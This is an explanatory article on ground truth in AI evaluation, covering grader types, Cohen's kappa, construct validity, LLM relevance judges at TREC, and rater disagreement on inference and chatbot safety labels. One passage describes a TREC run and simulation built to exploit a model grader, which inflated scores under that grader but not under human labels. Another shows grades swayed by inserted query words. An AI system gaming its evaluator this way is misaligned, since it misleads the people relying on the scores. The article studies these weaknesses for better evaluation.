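# Ground truth and its limits when people or models grade AI outputs

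## What ground truth means and how graders are checked

In AI testing, ground truth is the set of answers or labels that evaluators treat as correct when they score a system. In a typical test of a language model, evaluators run the model on a set of items, such as exam questions or programming tasks. A grader passes or fails each output, and the score is the share of outputs that pass. The grader may be a person, another model, a suite of software tests or a short script that compares the output with a stored reference answer. Anyone relying on the score needs to know where the correct answers came from and how often the grader is wrong.

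The term "ground truth" makes most of the answers it describes sound more certain than they are. It comes from remote sensing, the study of the earth's surface from aircraft and satellites, where people actually went out and measured the ground.

### From field measurements to labels

The oldest recorded use of "ground truth" is in an 1833 poem, where it means a fundamental truth. Woodhouse (2021), in *On ‘ground’ truth and why we should abandon the term*, searched military, newspaper and scientific archives for the technical sense and found it in CIA papers on aerial reconnaissance from early 1964. One of those papers lists the hourly weather reports for the 24 hours before the flight, flash photographs and airport logs that analysts wanted from the target area. Civilian scientists were using the term by the mid-1960s.

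NASA's *Earth Resources Program Ground Truth Session* (1967) describes work at a farming site in Weslaco, Texas. While an aircraft passed overhead with an infrared scanner, field parties in radio contact measured crops, soil moisture and surface temperature. They took the temperatures of large, even surfaces, including a highway, a reservoir and bare fallow soil. The researchers then plotted film density against measured temperature for these surfaces and used the curve to estimate the temperature of any other spot in the image. The ground temperatures were themselves approximate, because the instrument calculated them as if each surface radiated perfectly. For dry soil and green leaves, the result is close to the true temperature.

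Specialists soon had doubts about the term. Hoffer (1971), in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, reported that it had "fallen into disfavor", partly because collection mistakes had sometimes made the ground truth false. In temperature studies of lakes and rivers, a two-hour gap between the surface reading and the overflight was critical. Hoffer preferred "surface observations". Fifty years later, Woodhouse made a similar case from measurement theory. The usual term there is "accepted reference value", meaning a value from a method people trust more than the one they are testing. On this view, "ground truth" is a misleading colloquial name for the accepted reference value.

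Machine learning adopted the term "ground truth" but dropped the requirement of direct observation. In *Ground truth to fake geographies*, Gil-Fournier and Parikka (2020) describe the newer meaning as a set of given outcomes, "obtained by any means", with which developers compare a model's outcomes. In *Position*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) hold that every ground truth is a human construction. They list its common sources as direct measurement, expert interpretation, crowd consensus, and synthetic data. For language models, ground truth usually comes from people who supplied labels or, increasingly, from other models.

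Researchers still use "ground truth" to mean different things. For *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, Offenhuber (2025) interviewed machine learning experts and reviewed recent papers. Some writers mean the best available measure of an external fact. Others mean whatever labels the labelers gave, without claiming anything more about the world. A third group rejects the idea of a single correct label and treats disagreement among labelers as useful information. Many of the researchers would rather avoid the term.

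### The reference standard in medicine

Medical researchers judge a new diagnostic test by comparing its results with those of a "reference standard", their more modest term for ground truth. In *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting such studies, Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) define this as "the best available method for establishing the presence or absence" of the condition. They keep "gold standard" for one without errors.

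According to the *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators determine which reference standard is the best available. The guidance also requires that the reference standard not use the new test's result, because the test would then be graded partly against itself and its measured accuracy would be wrong. Where no reference standard exists and experts cannot construct one, the FDA recommends that manufacturers report only how far the new test agrees with an existing method. They should not call that agreement accuracy, because two methods can agree and both be wrong.

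The same difficulty arises when the new test is an AI system. *The problem with the ‘truth’* discusses models that diagnose endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. A developer could ask an expert radiologist to label MRI scans, but the model would learn to repeat that radiologist's opinion. The traditional reference standard is surgery, with or without microscopic examination of the tissue, but this too has known limitations. When a model disagrees with the surgical finding, it may be wrong or it may have found something the surgeon missed, but its score is the same either way.

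### Five kinds of grader

An answer key holds one reference answer for each item, and a script checks whether the output matches it. Evaluators who use a key assume that its answers are right, that no other answer should pass, and that the script will match a right answer however the model writes it. A key can also preserve old decisions that people have forgotten. Högberg and colleagues give the example of a popular 1981 dataset that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous, with labels taken from a field guide. Its compilers sensibly put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, but nobody recorded which ones they were, and later users have taken the labels as fact.

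A rater is a human grader, who may be a crowd worker, a trained assessor or a specialist in the field. Evaluators assume that raters know enough to judge and read the instructions as intended. They often also assume that a few raters can represent many other people. OpenAI employed 40 contractors to help align a GPT-3 model with human preferences. Its researchers warned, in a passage that Högberg and colleagues quote, that these contractors were "clearly not representative of the full spectrum of people" the model would affect.

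A model grader is a language model prompted or trained to grade outputs. Developers use model graders because they can grade thousands of answers in the time a human rater needs for a few. Developers usually justify a model grader by showing that it agrees with human raters, so they rely on every assumption they made about those raters. They also assume that the model responds to the quality being graded and not to something that often accompanies it, such as length or a confident tone. If the grader and the graded model had similar training, they may also make the same mistakes, which the grader will then fail to catch.

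An executable test runs a program and compares its behavior with the expected behavior, so nobody has to judge whether the code looks right. But a program can pass every test and still fail on an input the test writer didn't think of. A test can also reject a correct program by requiring a detail that the task didn't specify.

A proof checker is software, such as Lean, that verifies whether each step of a formal mathematical proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Of the five kinds, it leaves the least room for doubt about the steps themselves. Users still rely on the axioms and on the checker's core being correct, and a person has to read the formal statement to confirm that it means what mathematicians understand by the theorem.

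### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how much repeated or independent gradings of the same output agree. Validity is how well a grade measures the quality it is supposed to measure. People can easily mistake evidence of reliability for evidence of validity.

An arithmetic question might have the reference answer 1/2 and be graded by a script that passes an output only if it contains exactly those characters. If a model answers 0.5, the script will fail it even though the answer is correct. Rerunning the script, or running a second copy, will give the same verdict every time, so the script is perfectly reliable but wrong about this answer. Because repetition can't reveal the error, someone has to compare the verdict with something outside the script, for instance by asking a mathematician to read a sample of the failed answers.

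In *LLJ Cards*, a set of documentation guidelines for model graders, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) ask developers to test validity and reliability separately. They note that developers typically report the correlation between the model grader's scores and some reference metric, which covers only one aspect of validity. If raters and a model grader both give too much credit to confident answers, their scores will correlate highly even though both are measuring confidence.

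### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement between two graders is the percentage of outputs on which they give the same verdict. This flatters graders who pass almost everything, because they would often coincide even if neither read the answers. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now known as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

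A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose that graders A and B each grade the same 100 answers, with these results:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| A fails | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 80 + 5 = 85 answers, so observed agreement is 85%. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each grader kept the same overall pass rate but gave verdicts at random. Both would pass an answer with probability 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.766, and both would fail it with probability 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.016, so chance agreement is about 78%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.31 using unrounded figures, which means the graders' agreement is less than a third of the way from chance to perfect.

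On one widely copied scale, a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 counts as "fair", but the scale is based on its inventors' opinion. Kappa also depends on the mix of answers. If A and B had passed the same 45 answers, failed the same 40, and disagreed on the same 15 as before, they would again agree on 85%, but chance agreement would drop to about 50% and kappa would rise to about 0.70. Comparing kappas from two different test sets can therefore be misleading, so it helps to see the full table.

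### False positives and false negatives

Kappa treats the two graders alike and leaves open which of them is right. Error rates require a decision on that point. A false positive is a wrong output that the grader passes, and a false negative is a correct output that the grader fails. The rates are:

- false positive rate = wrong outputs that the grader passes / all wrong outputs
- false negative rate = correct outputs that the grader fails / all correct outputs

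In medical terms, if "correct" is the condition to detect, the false negative rate is 1 minus the sensitivity and the false positive rate is 1 minus the specificity.

Now suppose B is a careful expert whose verdicts count as ground truth, and A is a model grader under test. A passed 8 of the 13 answers B failed, a false positive rate of 62%, and failed 7 of the 87 answers B passed, a false negative rate of 8%. So a grader that is "85% accurate" can still pass most of the wrong answers. If A's verdicts were the ground truth instead, the same table would give B a false positive rate of 58% (7 of 12) and a false negative rate of 9% (8 of 88).

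These figures are also rough. With only 13 wrong answers, a 95% confidence interval for A's false positive rate runs from about 36% to 82%. To estimate a grader's error rates, evaluators usually collect a calibration set, a small sample with labels they trust. They can then use the rates to correct a raw score. The sample has to resemble the material the grader will grade later. Bossuyt and colleagues warn that a medical test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the patients and the setting, and there is no reason to expect graders of AI outputs to be different.

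### Construct validity

A test can fail to measure the quality it is meant to measure, such as reasoning, helpfulness or safety, even when the grader matches the ground truth on every item. That quality is called a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which the test's score supports claims about it.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how language model benchmarks, the standard tests in the field, deal with this. The team began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those and kept 445. The review itself therefore relied on graders. The team checked the model's screening against human labels for 50 articles, and two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, with an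 average agreement of 0.52 on a variant of kappa. This agreement is only moderate, so the review's figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest.

Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, with "harmlessness" a typical case. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. For scoring, 81.3% relied at least partly on an exact match with a reference answer, 17.1% on a model grader and 13.0% on human ratings. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and stops in 2024, so the share using model graders may well be higher today.

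Bean and colleagues examined one popular benchmark, GSM8K, in detail. It is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning by having models answer school word problems, and an answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the stored one. They consider it generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics, but are more cautious about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general. Models did markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, which suggests that some had been trained on the originals and that a score can overstate ability even when every stored answer is correct.

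Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests of the same construct ranked the models in a similar order. For safety constructs, the rankings often correlated only weakly. Two tests may define safety differently, each with good reason, so a weak correlation doesn't necessarily mean that either is faulty. Tests of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated with each other as strongly as tests of the same capability did, so they may not measure separate abilities. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests, which suggests that the accuracy score may largely reflect reasoning. Desai and colleagues add that this score is often the only bias result companies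 report when they release a commercial model.

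## Search results: replacing human relevance assessors with a model

To find out whether a new version of a search engine ranks documents better than the old one, developers need to know which documents are relevant to each search. People have labeled documents for relevance since the 1960s, and some researchers now want a language model to do it instead.

### How Cranfield and TREC fix what is relevant

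The method of scoring search systems against human relevance judgments comes from experiments that Cyril Cleverdon ran at Cranfield in England. He fixed a collection of documents and a list of information needs, and people labeled every document as relevant or not to every need. Any search system could then be scored on this "test collection". Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, notes that the method simplifies by assuming that relevance means being on topic, that one document's relevance doesn't depend on any other document, and that the judgments stand for those of all users.

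The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) applies the method on a larger scale. NIST, the US standards agency, has run it every year since the early 1990s. Research groups run their systems on the same documents and the same information needs, which TREC calls topics. A system's full set of results is called a "run". The collections are too big to label completely, and the one used in 2024 held more than 113 million passages. NIST therefore uses pooling. It takes the top results from many runs (the first 20 in 2024), merges them into one pool per topic, and gives the pool to a rater, whom TREC calls an assessor. Everything outside the pool counts as not relevant.

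Most of the assessors are retired intelligence analysts, and NIST trains them for each task (Soboroff and Awad, 2026, *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*). The work is slow. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) reports that in one early campaign with 50 topics and 129 systems, assessors spent more than 700 hours judging over 86,000 documents, at a cost of about $15,000. That is roughly 30 seconds per document.

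Pooling could be unfair to a system that didn't contribute to the pool and finds relevant documents no other system finds. Justin Zobel tested this by rescoring each run as though the relevant documents that only it had found had never entered the pool. On the 1996 collection, those documents had raised a run's score by only 0.5% on average and 3.5% at most. Pooling does fail when the pool is shallow for the size of the collection. In a collection built in 2005, one common type of document filled the pools, and the labels were biased against systems that retrieved other types.

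### Why a ranking can survive disputed labels

Assessors disagree with each other, and the same assessor may judge a document differently on another day. Researchers had long known this, but Harter (1996) wrote in *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness* that the effect on system scores was still "almost completely unstudied". Voorhees (1998), working at NIST, then ranked the same systems using different assessors' labels. The labels differed substantially, but the rankings correlated very highly.

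Search researchers usually measure such a correlation with Kendall's tau. They take every possible pair of systems and count the share that the two rankings put in opposite order:

tau = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs in opposite order)

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means half the pairs have swapped, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

Rankings of systems can stay the same even when assessors disagree about labels. Suppose one assessor finds eight relevant passages in system A's results and four in system B's, and a stricter assessor rejects a quarter of each, leaving six for A and three for B. They disagree about three passages, but A still has twice as many relevant ones as B. On some topics the stricter assessor will happen to reject more of A's passages, and on others more of B's, but these differences largely cancel out over several dozen topics.

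Labeling errors don't cancel out if they favor one kind of system. Voorhees's result made Soboroff wonder how random the labels could become before they no longer ranked systems correctly. In 2001, he and two colleagues labeled random documents from the pools as relevant, and the best systems looked like the worst. Aslam and Savell later explained why. In one TREC collection, an average of 11 systems had retrieved each relevant document, compared with three for each irrelevant one. The random labels had in effect rewarded systems for retrieving the same documents as other systems, so a system that succeeded by finding relevant documents the others missed scored poorly.

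Changing a few labels can also reverse the order of two systems with nearly equal scores. Using a single model as the assessor adds another risk, because its tendencies would affect every topic. TREC divides its topics among several people, so one person's tendencies affect only some of the topics.

### Umbrela and the case for full replacement

Microsoft disclosed that Bing had used language models, alongside expert human labelers, for most of its offline measurements since late 2022. It didn't release the software, but Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) built an open-source reproduction, *UMBRELA*. UMBRELA prompts a language model to grade how relevant a passage is to a query, from 0 for an unrelated passage to 3 for one that is dedicated to the query and contains an answer. The model must consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy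 the passage is, and then return only the number.

Umbrela's largest test was at TREC 2024. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) used 301 queries from recent Bing logs, so that models were unlikely to have seen relevance labels for them in training. Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs. NIST assessors judged 27 of the queries in the usual way, without help, and GPT-4o judged all 301 with the Umbrela prompt. The researchers scored every run on the 27 shared queries with both sets of labels. Their main measure was nDCG, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages are nearer the top. They also measured recall, the share of all relevant passages that a run finds.

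| Measure | Tau on scores averaged over 27 topics | Average tau on single topics |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG, first 20 results | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| nDCG, first 100 results | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Recall, first 100 results | 0.929 | 0.829 |

A tau of 0.890 means that the model and the assessors disagreed about the order of one pair of systems in 18. On a single topic, they disagreed about more than one pair in five. Much of the agreement therefore comes from averaging across topics. With nine topics instead of 27, tau dropped to 0.768. The researchers concluded that Umbrela can replace human assessors for comparing whole runs.

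The labels differed more. Assessors marked 172 of the 332 passages in an average pool as irrelevant, while Umbrela marked only 108. Both gave the top grade of 3 to 263 passages, but assessors gave a 2 to another 384 that Umbrela graded 3. Some disagreements have no obvious answer. For a query about disposing of electronic devices, Umbrela gave the top grade to a passage on recycling batteries and light bulbs, and the assessor marked it irrelevant. In other cases the assessor seems to have made a mistake. One query asked why cancer rates are higher "on the east coast", and the assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage.

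No second human assessor judged the same topics in the study. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't say whether Umbrela differs from a human assessor more than two human assessors differ from each other.

### The ceiling argument

Soboroff co-authored the TREC 2024 study, but in his own paper he argues against using models this way. He starts by observing that retrieval and assessment are the same task, since search systems and assessors both predict which documents are relevant. Evaluators treat one set of predictions as the truth and measure the other against it.

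A search system gets a perfect score if it ranks every document labeled relevant ahead of all the others, so whoever writes the labels determines what counts as perfect. A system that is more accurate than the labels loses points when it retrieves a relevant document that the labels omit, or when it puts a document mistakenly labeled relevant near the bottom.

Human labels impose the same kind of limit. A second human assessor, scored as if they were a search system, would also get less than a perfect score. Soboroff accepts that limit because search systems are meant to match human understanding. When a model writes the labels, the limit is that model's ability at the time. A better model released the following year would lose points wherever it improved on the old one.

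The argument shows only that a system better than the labels can't get a perfect score. Such a system may still score 0.8 while its rivals score 0.6, and the ranking would be correct. The ranking goes wrong if a rival shares the labels' mistakes and gets credit for them. That is a realistic worry, since developers build search systems from the same language models that produce the labels.

Soboroff argues that if a model could label documents with fewer mistakes than a person, developers should simply use it as the search system. Running it on millions of documents for every query is still too expensive, but developers can afford to run it on the top hundred.

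### When every system contains its grader

Many search systems first use a fast method to fetch a few hundred passages, then use a slower model, called a re-ranker, to improve the order of the best ones. Umbrela can serve as a re-ranker without changes, because sorting passages by its grades produces a ranking.

*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) describes a run entered at TREC 2024 to exploit grading by a model. The team merged the top results of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them using a published prompt different from Umbrela's, and then had it compare the best passages in pairs. The run ranked fifth under Umbrela's labels and 28th under the human assessors' labels.

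They then simulated what would happen if every team used the grader as a component:

1. They took the runs of the 75 systems in their TREC 2024 data.
2. They reordered each run by the grades Umbrela had given its passages in the track itself, and left passages with equal grades in their original order.
3. They scored the reordered runs with the assessors' labels, and again with the Umbrela grades they had just used for the reordering.
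4. They compared the two resulting rankings, for the 60 best systems by human labels and for smaller groups at the top.

| Systems compared | Tau for the original runs | Tau after re-ranking with Umbrela |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

Re-ranking with Umbrela improved the systems, consistently raising their scores on the human assessors' labels, but it made Umbrela unusable for evaluating them. After re-ranking, twelve systems had a near-perfect nDCG above 0.95 on Umbrela's labels, but between 0.68 and 0.72 on the assessors' labels.

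The tau of −0.40 for the top five is the most striking figure but the least reliable. Five systems form only ten pairs, so seven pairs swapped, and with 27 topics and such close scores this could be chance. Among the top 20, most of the disagreement existed before any re-ranking. The drop in tau across the top 60 is better evidence, since the share of swapped pairs rose from 8% to 18%.

The simulation is also a worst case, because it used the same stored grades to choose passages and to score the results. A team with another model or prompt would reproduce fewer of the grader's mistakes, although the run that came fifth shows that an approximate copy of the grader can be enough. This can happen without self-preference, the tendency of model graders to favor text from similar models, because the systems here return passages from the web and gain by choosing the ones the grader would choose.

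### Models as helpers to assessors

Faggioli and colleagues described a scale that runs from unaided human assessors to full automation, with many ways to divide the work in between. For example, a model might summarize documents for the assessor, or propose a grade and a reason that the assessor accepts or rejects.

In the TREC 2024 study, assessors also worked with Umbrela in two ways on further topics. In the first, Umbrela removed the passages it graded 0 and assessors judged the rest, which cut their reading by about 40%. In the second, assessors also saw Umbrela's grades for the remaining passages and could change them. Upadhyay and colleagues found no clear benefit from involving humans in either way. But each topic went through only one of the human procedures, so they had to compare assisted and unaided assessors on different topics. Assessors who saw the grades agreed with Umbrela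 more on single topics (a tau of 0.718 for the first 20 results, against 0.553 for unaided assessors), but they may have just deferred to those grades.

Soboroff would rather have the model check the assessor's judgments for possible mistakes. He warns that the software shouldn't just display "Did you mean 'relevant'?", because people tend to trust computers more than they should.

In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) train a separate small model for each topic on the labels of the person who judged it, then use the model to label documents that person never saw. With 128 human labels per topic, this method compared systems more accurately than the usual practice of counting unjudged documents as irrelevant. It also fits Soboroff's exception, which allows a model to write labels if it has more information about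 relevance to those topics than the systems under test. The experiments only used topics with at least 50 relevant documents, so it's unclear how well the method works for topics with few.

### Grades that are too high

Other models have also graded too high, as Umbrela did in 2024. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on TREC passages from 2019 and 2020. When the models chose between "relevant" and "not relevant", they overrated 19% to 45% of passages and underrated 2% to 11%. On the four-grade scale they overrated 45% to 67%, mostly by giving irrelevant passages middling grades.

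The models' confidence, measured by the probability they assigned to the chosen label, didn't help identify errors because it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. Grades also depended on features other than meaning. They fell when the researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to shorten a passage, even though the same model had judged the meaning unchanged.

In another experiment, the researchers added a sentence to irrelevant passages. For the query "do goldfish grow", one added sentence used "goldfish" and "grow" only as an example of word grouping. The researchers concluded that grades can be highly sensitive to such surface cues.

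The four models are small, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the exact rates don't carry over to the larger models TREC uses. The kind of error matters more than the rate. If a model overrates every system's results equally, it can leave the ranking intact, as a lenient assessor can. But a model that overrates documents for containing the query's words will favor systems that search by matching words, and averaging over more topics won't remove that advantage. In *Judging the Judges*, Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) compared 42 sets of model labels for the same TREC data and found that many ranked systems consistently but differed in how high they graded.

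### What TREC did in 2025 and 2026

TREC kept its human assessors in 2025 and also had models grade results. One of its tasks was retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for passages and writes an answer that cites them. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, report that assessors covered 22 of the 105 topics while a group of models graded the same passages. The human and model grades ranked whole runs similarly but differed more on single topics. Teams could also enter their own model assessors, the best of which had an agreement of only 0.30 to 0.34 with the human labels.

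Models influenced even the human labels. Software generated the topics, and for each one GPT-4.1 drafted a list of subtopics that people then reviewed and edited. A passage's grade depended on how many of those subtopics it covered.

Model grading was more generous than human grading for written answers, as it was for passages. Assessors checked by hand how many essential facts each of 20 systems had included, and GPT-4.1 repeated the check with the same list of facts. All 20 scored higher with GPT-4.1, and the top two changed places, with the first rising from 0.39 to 0.48 and the second from 0.37 to 0.50.

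A 2025 task on judging the trustworthiness of news also used human judgments for its official results. Its organizers added a model grader so that later systems could get comparable scores, as they explain in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026).

By then, different TREC tasks were using different model graders. The proposal *TREC Auto Judge* notes that there was little evidence that any of them was the best choice. In a pilot, *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) applied the Umbrela prompt to the written answers from the 2025 RAG task. The rankings produced with two open models had a tau of 0.49 and 0.51 with the official ranking, far below the 0.89 for passages a year earlier. On the news task, a simple formula based on matching words and length did better than either model.

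For a third task, the official scores came from a program built on a Llama model. The Qwen-based grader usually did better on the other two tasks, but on this one the Llama-based grader did better on most measures. Farzi and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the grader and the scoring program share a model family. A test of model graders can therefore also be circular if its ground truth came from another model.

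In 2026 TREC added a separate task to test model graders. NIST's *Call for Participation* invited teams to grade other tasks' runs before the official human assessments existed. Under the TREC Auto-Judge schedule, the teams' grades were due in mid-October and the human assessments were to be released only after the November conference, so no grader could have learned them in training. The test still depends on NIST paying for assessors. In its *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026), NIST says it tries to support manual assessment for as many tasks as possible but can't predict its resources.

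## Harmful speech and sentence meaning: when raters disagree without error

Search developers can tolerate disputed labels because the disputes largely cancel out over many topics. But a developer who wants to know whether one chatbot reply is unsafe, or whether one sentence follows from another, needs that label to be right. On both tasks, careful raters who understand the instructions often disagree.

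Researchers use the term "human label variation" for cases where raters give the same item different labels, each for a valid reason. Raters can also disagree because of an error, such as misreading the text or clicking the wrong button. The labels alone don't show which has happened.

### Does one sentence follow from another?

In natural language inference, a rater reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). SNLI and MNLI are two standard collections of such pairs. To build SNLI, people read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false (*SHALA-LLM*, 2026). Each test item in both collections has five labels, and evaluators took the majority label as ground truth.

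In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) checked how well five labels represent a larger group. They collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items on which only three of the original five labels had matched. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, also includes 1,532 items from a related task, for a total of 464,500 labels.

The researchers wanted to measure disagreement, so they couldn't use it to spot careless workers. Instead, they tested workers on easy items where more than 95% of earlier raters had chosen the same label. About 40% of applicants failed the entry test, and the researchers later blocked 14% for poor accuracy.

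The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. In one SNLI item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original labels were "entailment", but 93 of the 100 new raters chose "neutral". The larger group settled that item, but it split 50 to 50 on whether a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute is "falling to safety".

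Nie and colleagues deliberately picked disputed items, so these rates don't describe the full collections. The changed labels make up about 4% of the SNLI development set and about 5% of the MNLI development set, each of which has roughly 10,000 items.

### What a majority vote discards

One MNLI premise describes a group of men who go out for a drink after work and find a tall blonde woman at the bar, with "a fabulous face and figure to match". The hypothesis is that the men didn't appreciate her figure. Of the 100 raters, 56 chose "contradiction" and 44 chose "neutral". Raters who take the narrator to be speaking for the men will see a contradiction, while those who notice that the premise doesn't include the men's own opinion will answer "neutral".

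A majority vote labels this item "contradiction", just as it would if all 100 raters had agreed. A model that answers "neutral" gets no credit, although nearly half the raters gave that answer.

The stored label also depends on who was on the panel. If 56% of all possible raters favor "contradiction", a random panel of five will produce a "neutral" majority 39% of the time. Even 100 votes leave some doubt, because the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 46% to 66%.

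Nie and colleagues measured this effect by recruiting another 100 raters for a sample of 200 items from each source. On the MNLI items, the new group's majority label matched that of the previous 100 raters 86% of the time, but matched the original five-label majority only 66% of the time. A model that scored 80% on the original labels for these items would match them more often than the new group's majority did.

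The language models of 2020 were right about 90% of the time on the items with the most agreement and about half the time on those with the least. They were also poor at predicting how raters would split. On the MNLI items, giving each of the three labels equal probability came closer to the human split than any of the nine models tested. Those models are out of date, but researchers still use ChaosNLI to compare newer models with the human split, as in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026).

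### Asking raters to find their own errors

A 50-50 split could still come from many people making mistakes. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) aimed to separate mistakes from real differences. Four raters labeled 500 of the MNLI items from ChaosNLI, choosing one or more labels per item and writing a sentence to explain each choice. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations made sense for its label, with their own explanations mixed in anonymously.

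The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation. By this rule, 129 of the 878 distinct labels across the 500 items, or about 15%, were errors. The remaining labels still averaged 1.5 per item, so removing the errors didn't remove the disagreement.

One item shows how the method works and where it is weak. The premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One rater chose "entailment", apparently after misreading cents as dollars, and all four raters later rejected the explanation for that label. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) notes that people can see that a label is wrong without knowing the right one. Two raters chose "neutral" because the premise gives only the low end of the price. The fourth chose "contradiction" and later took it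 back, so that label counts as an error, even though two of the other three raters accepted the explanation for it.

Raters may also have abandoned a reasonable label after reading what the others wrote. The 15% is therefore the share of labels that raters no longer defended, which could be higher or lower than the share that were mistakes.

### Is the chatbot's reply safe?

Judgments of harm depend on raters' values as well as on how they read the text. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad reply. In the more detailed of its two sets, 123 raters in the US judged all 350 conversations on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. The researchers discarded 19 raters for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label. If a rater answered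 "yes" to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater. Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

The other set has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 raters in the US and India. *SimBench* (2025) reprints one of these conversations. The user says they are fine and agrees that everything worked out, and the chatbot answers, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." One rater could find this considerate, while another could suspect that the user is hiding distress and think the chatbot is discouraging them from talking about it.

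Aroyo and colleagues recruited raters of different ages and ethnic groups to see whether some groups agree more among themselves. Which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed most by a standard reliability statistic, while white raters agreed most when the researchers counted how many chose the most popular answer. Each group had only 13 to 25 people, so the results are weak evidence about the wider population.

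The researchers also compared the crowd's majority label with a label from an in-house safety expert, which five other experts had checked. The two labels differed on 34% of the conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30%, and the reverse happened in only 4%. Majority voting probably explains part of the gap, because a conversation that 40% of raters find unsafe still gets the label "safe". The experts also write the raters' guidelines, so their labels may reflect company policy more than users' reactions.

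In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labeling from 2020 to 2025 and described a "ground truth illusion", in which developers treat disagreement as noise around a single right answer. They argue that majority voting silences minorities, and that poorly paid workers guess what the client wants for fear of losing pay. In one experiment they cite, changing the demographic makeup of a simulated jury changed 14% of verdicts on whether a comment was toxic. The review groups papers by theme and doesn't estimate how much disagreement comes from different values and how much from carelessness.

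### A test for one truth or several

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a method from psychology and survey research, where statisticians have long split an answer into a true value and several kinds of error. They model a rater's tendency to give the correct label as a sum:

tendency = shared truth + item difficulty + rater bias + situational noise

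A standard formula then turns this tendency into a probability. For tasks where people may legitimately differ, they add a further term, the rater's own interpretation of the item. They illustrate the terms with invented remarks that raters have to label as offensive or not:

- **Interpretation:** One rater always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does.
- **Item difficulty:** "Oh, that's just perfect" may be praise or sarcasm, and without context neither rater can settle on a label.
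- **Rater bias:** Two raters both consider sarcasm offensive, but one regularly fails to notice it in "Whatever you say, boss."
- **Situational noise:** A rater who doesn't find "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard" offensive labels it offensive once by mistake, then gives the intended label the next time.

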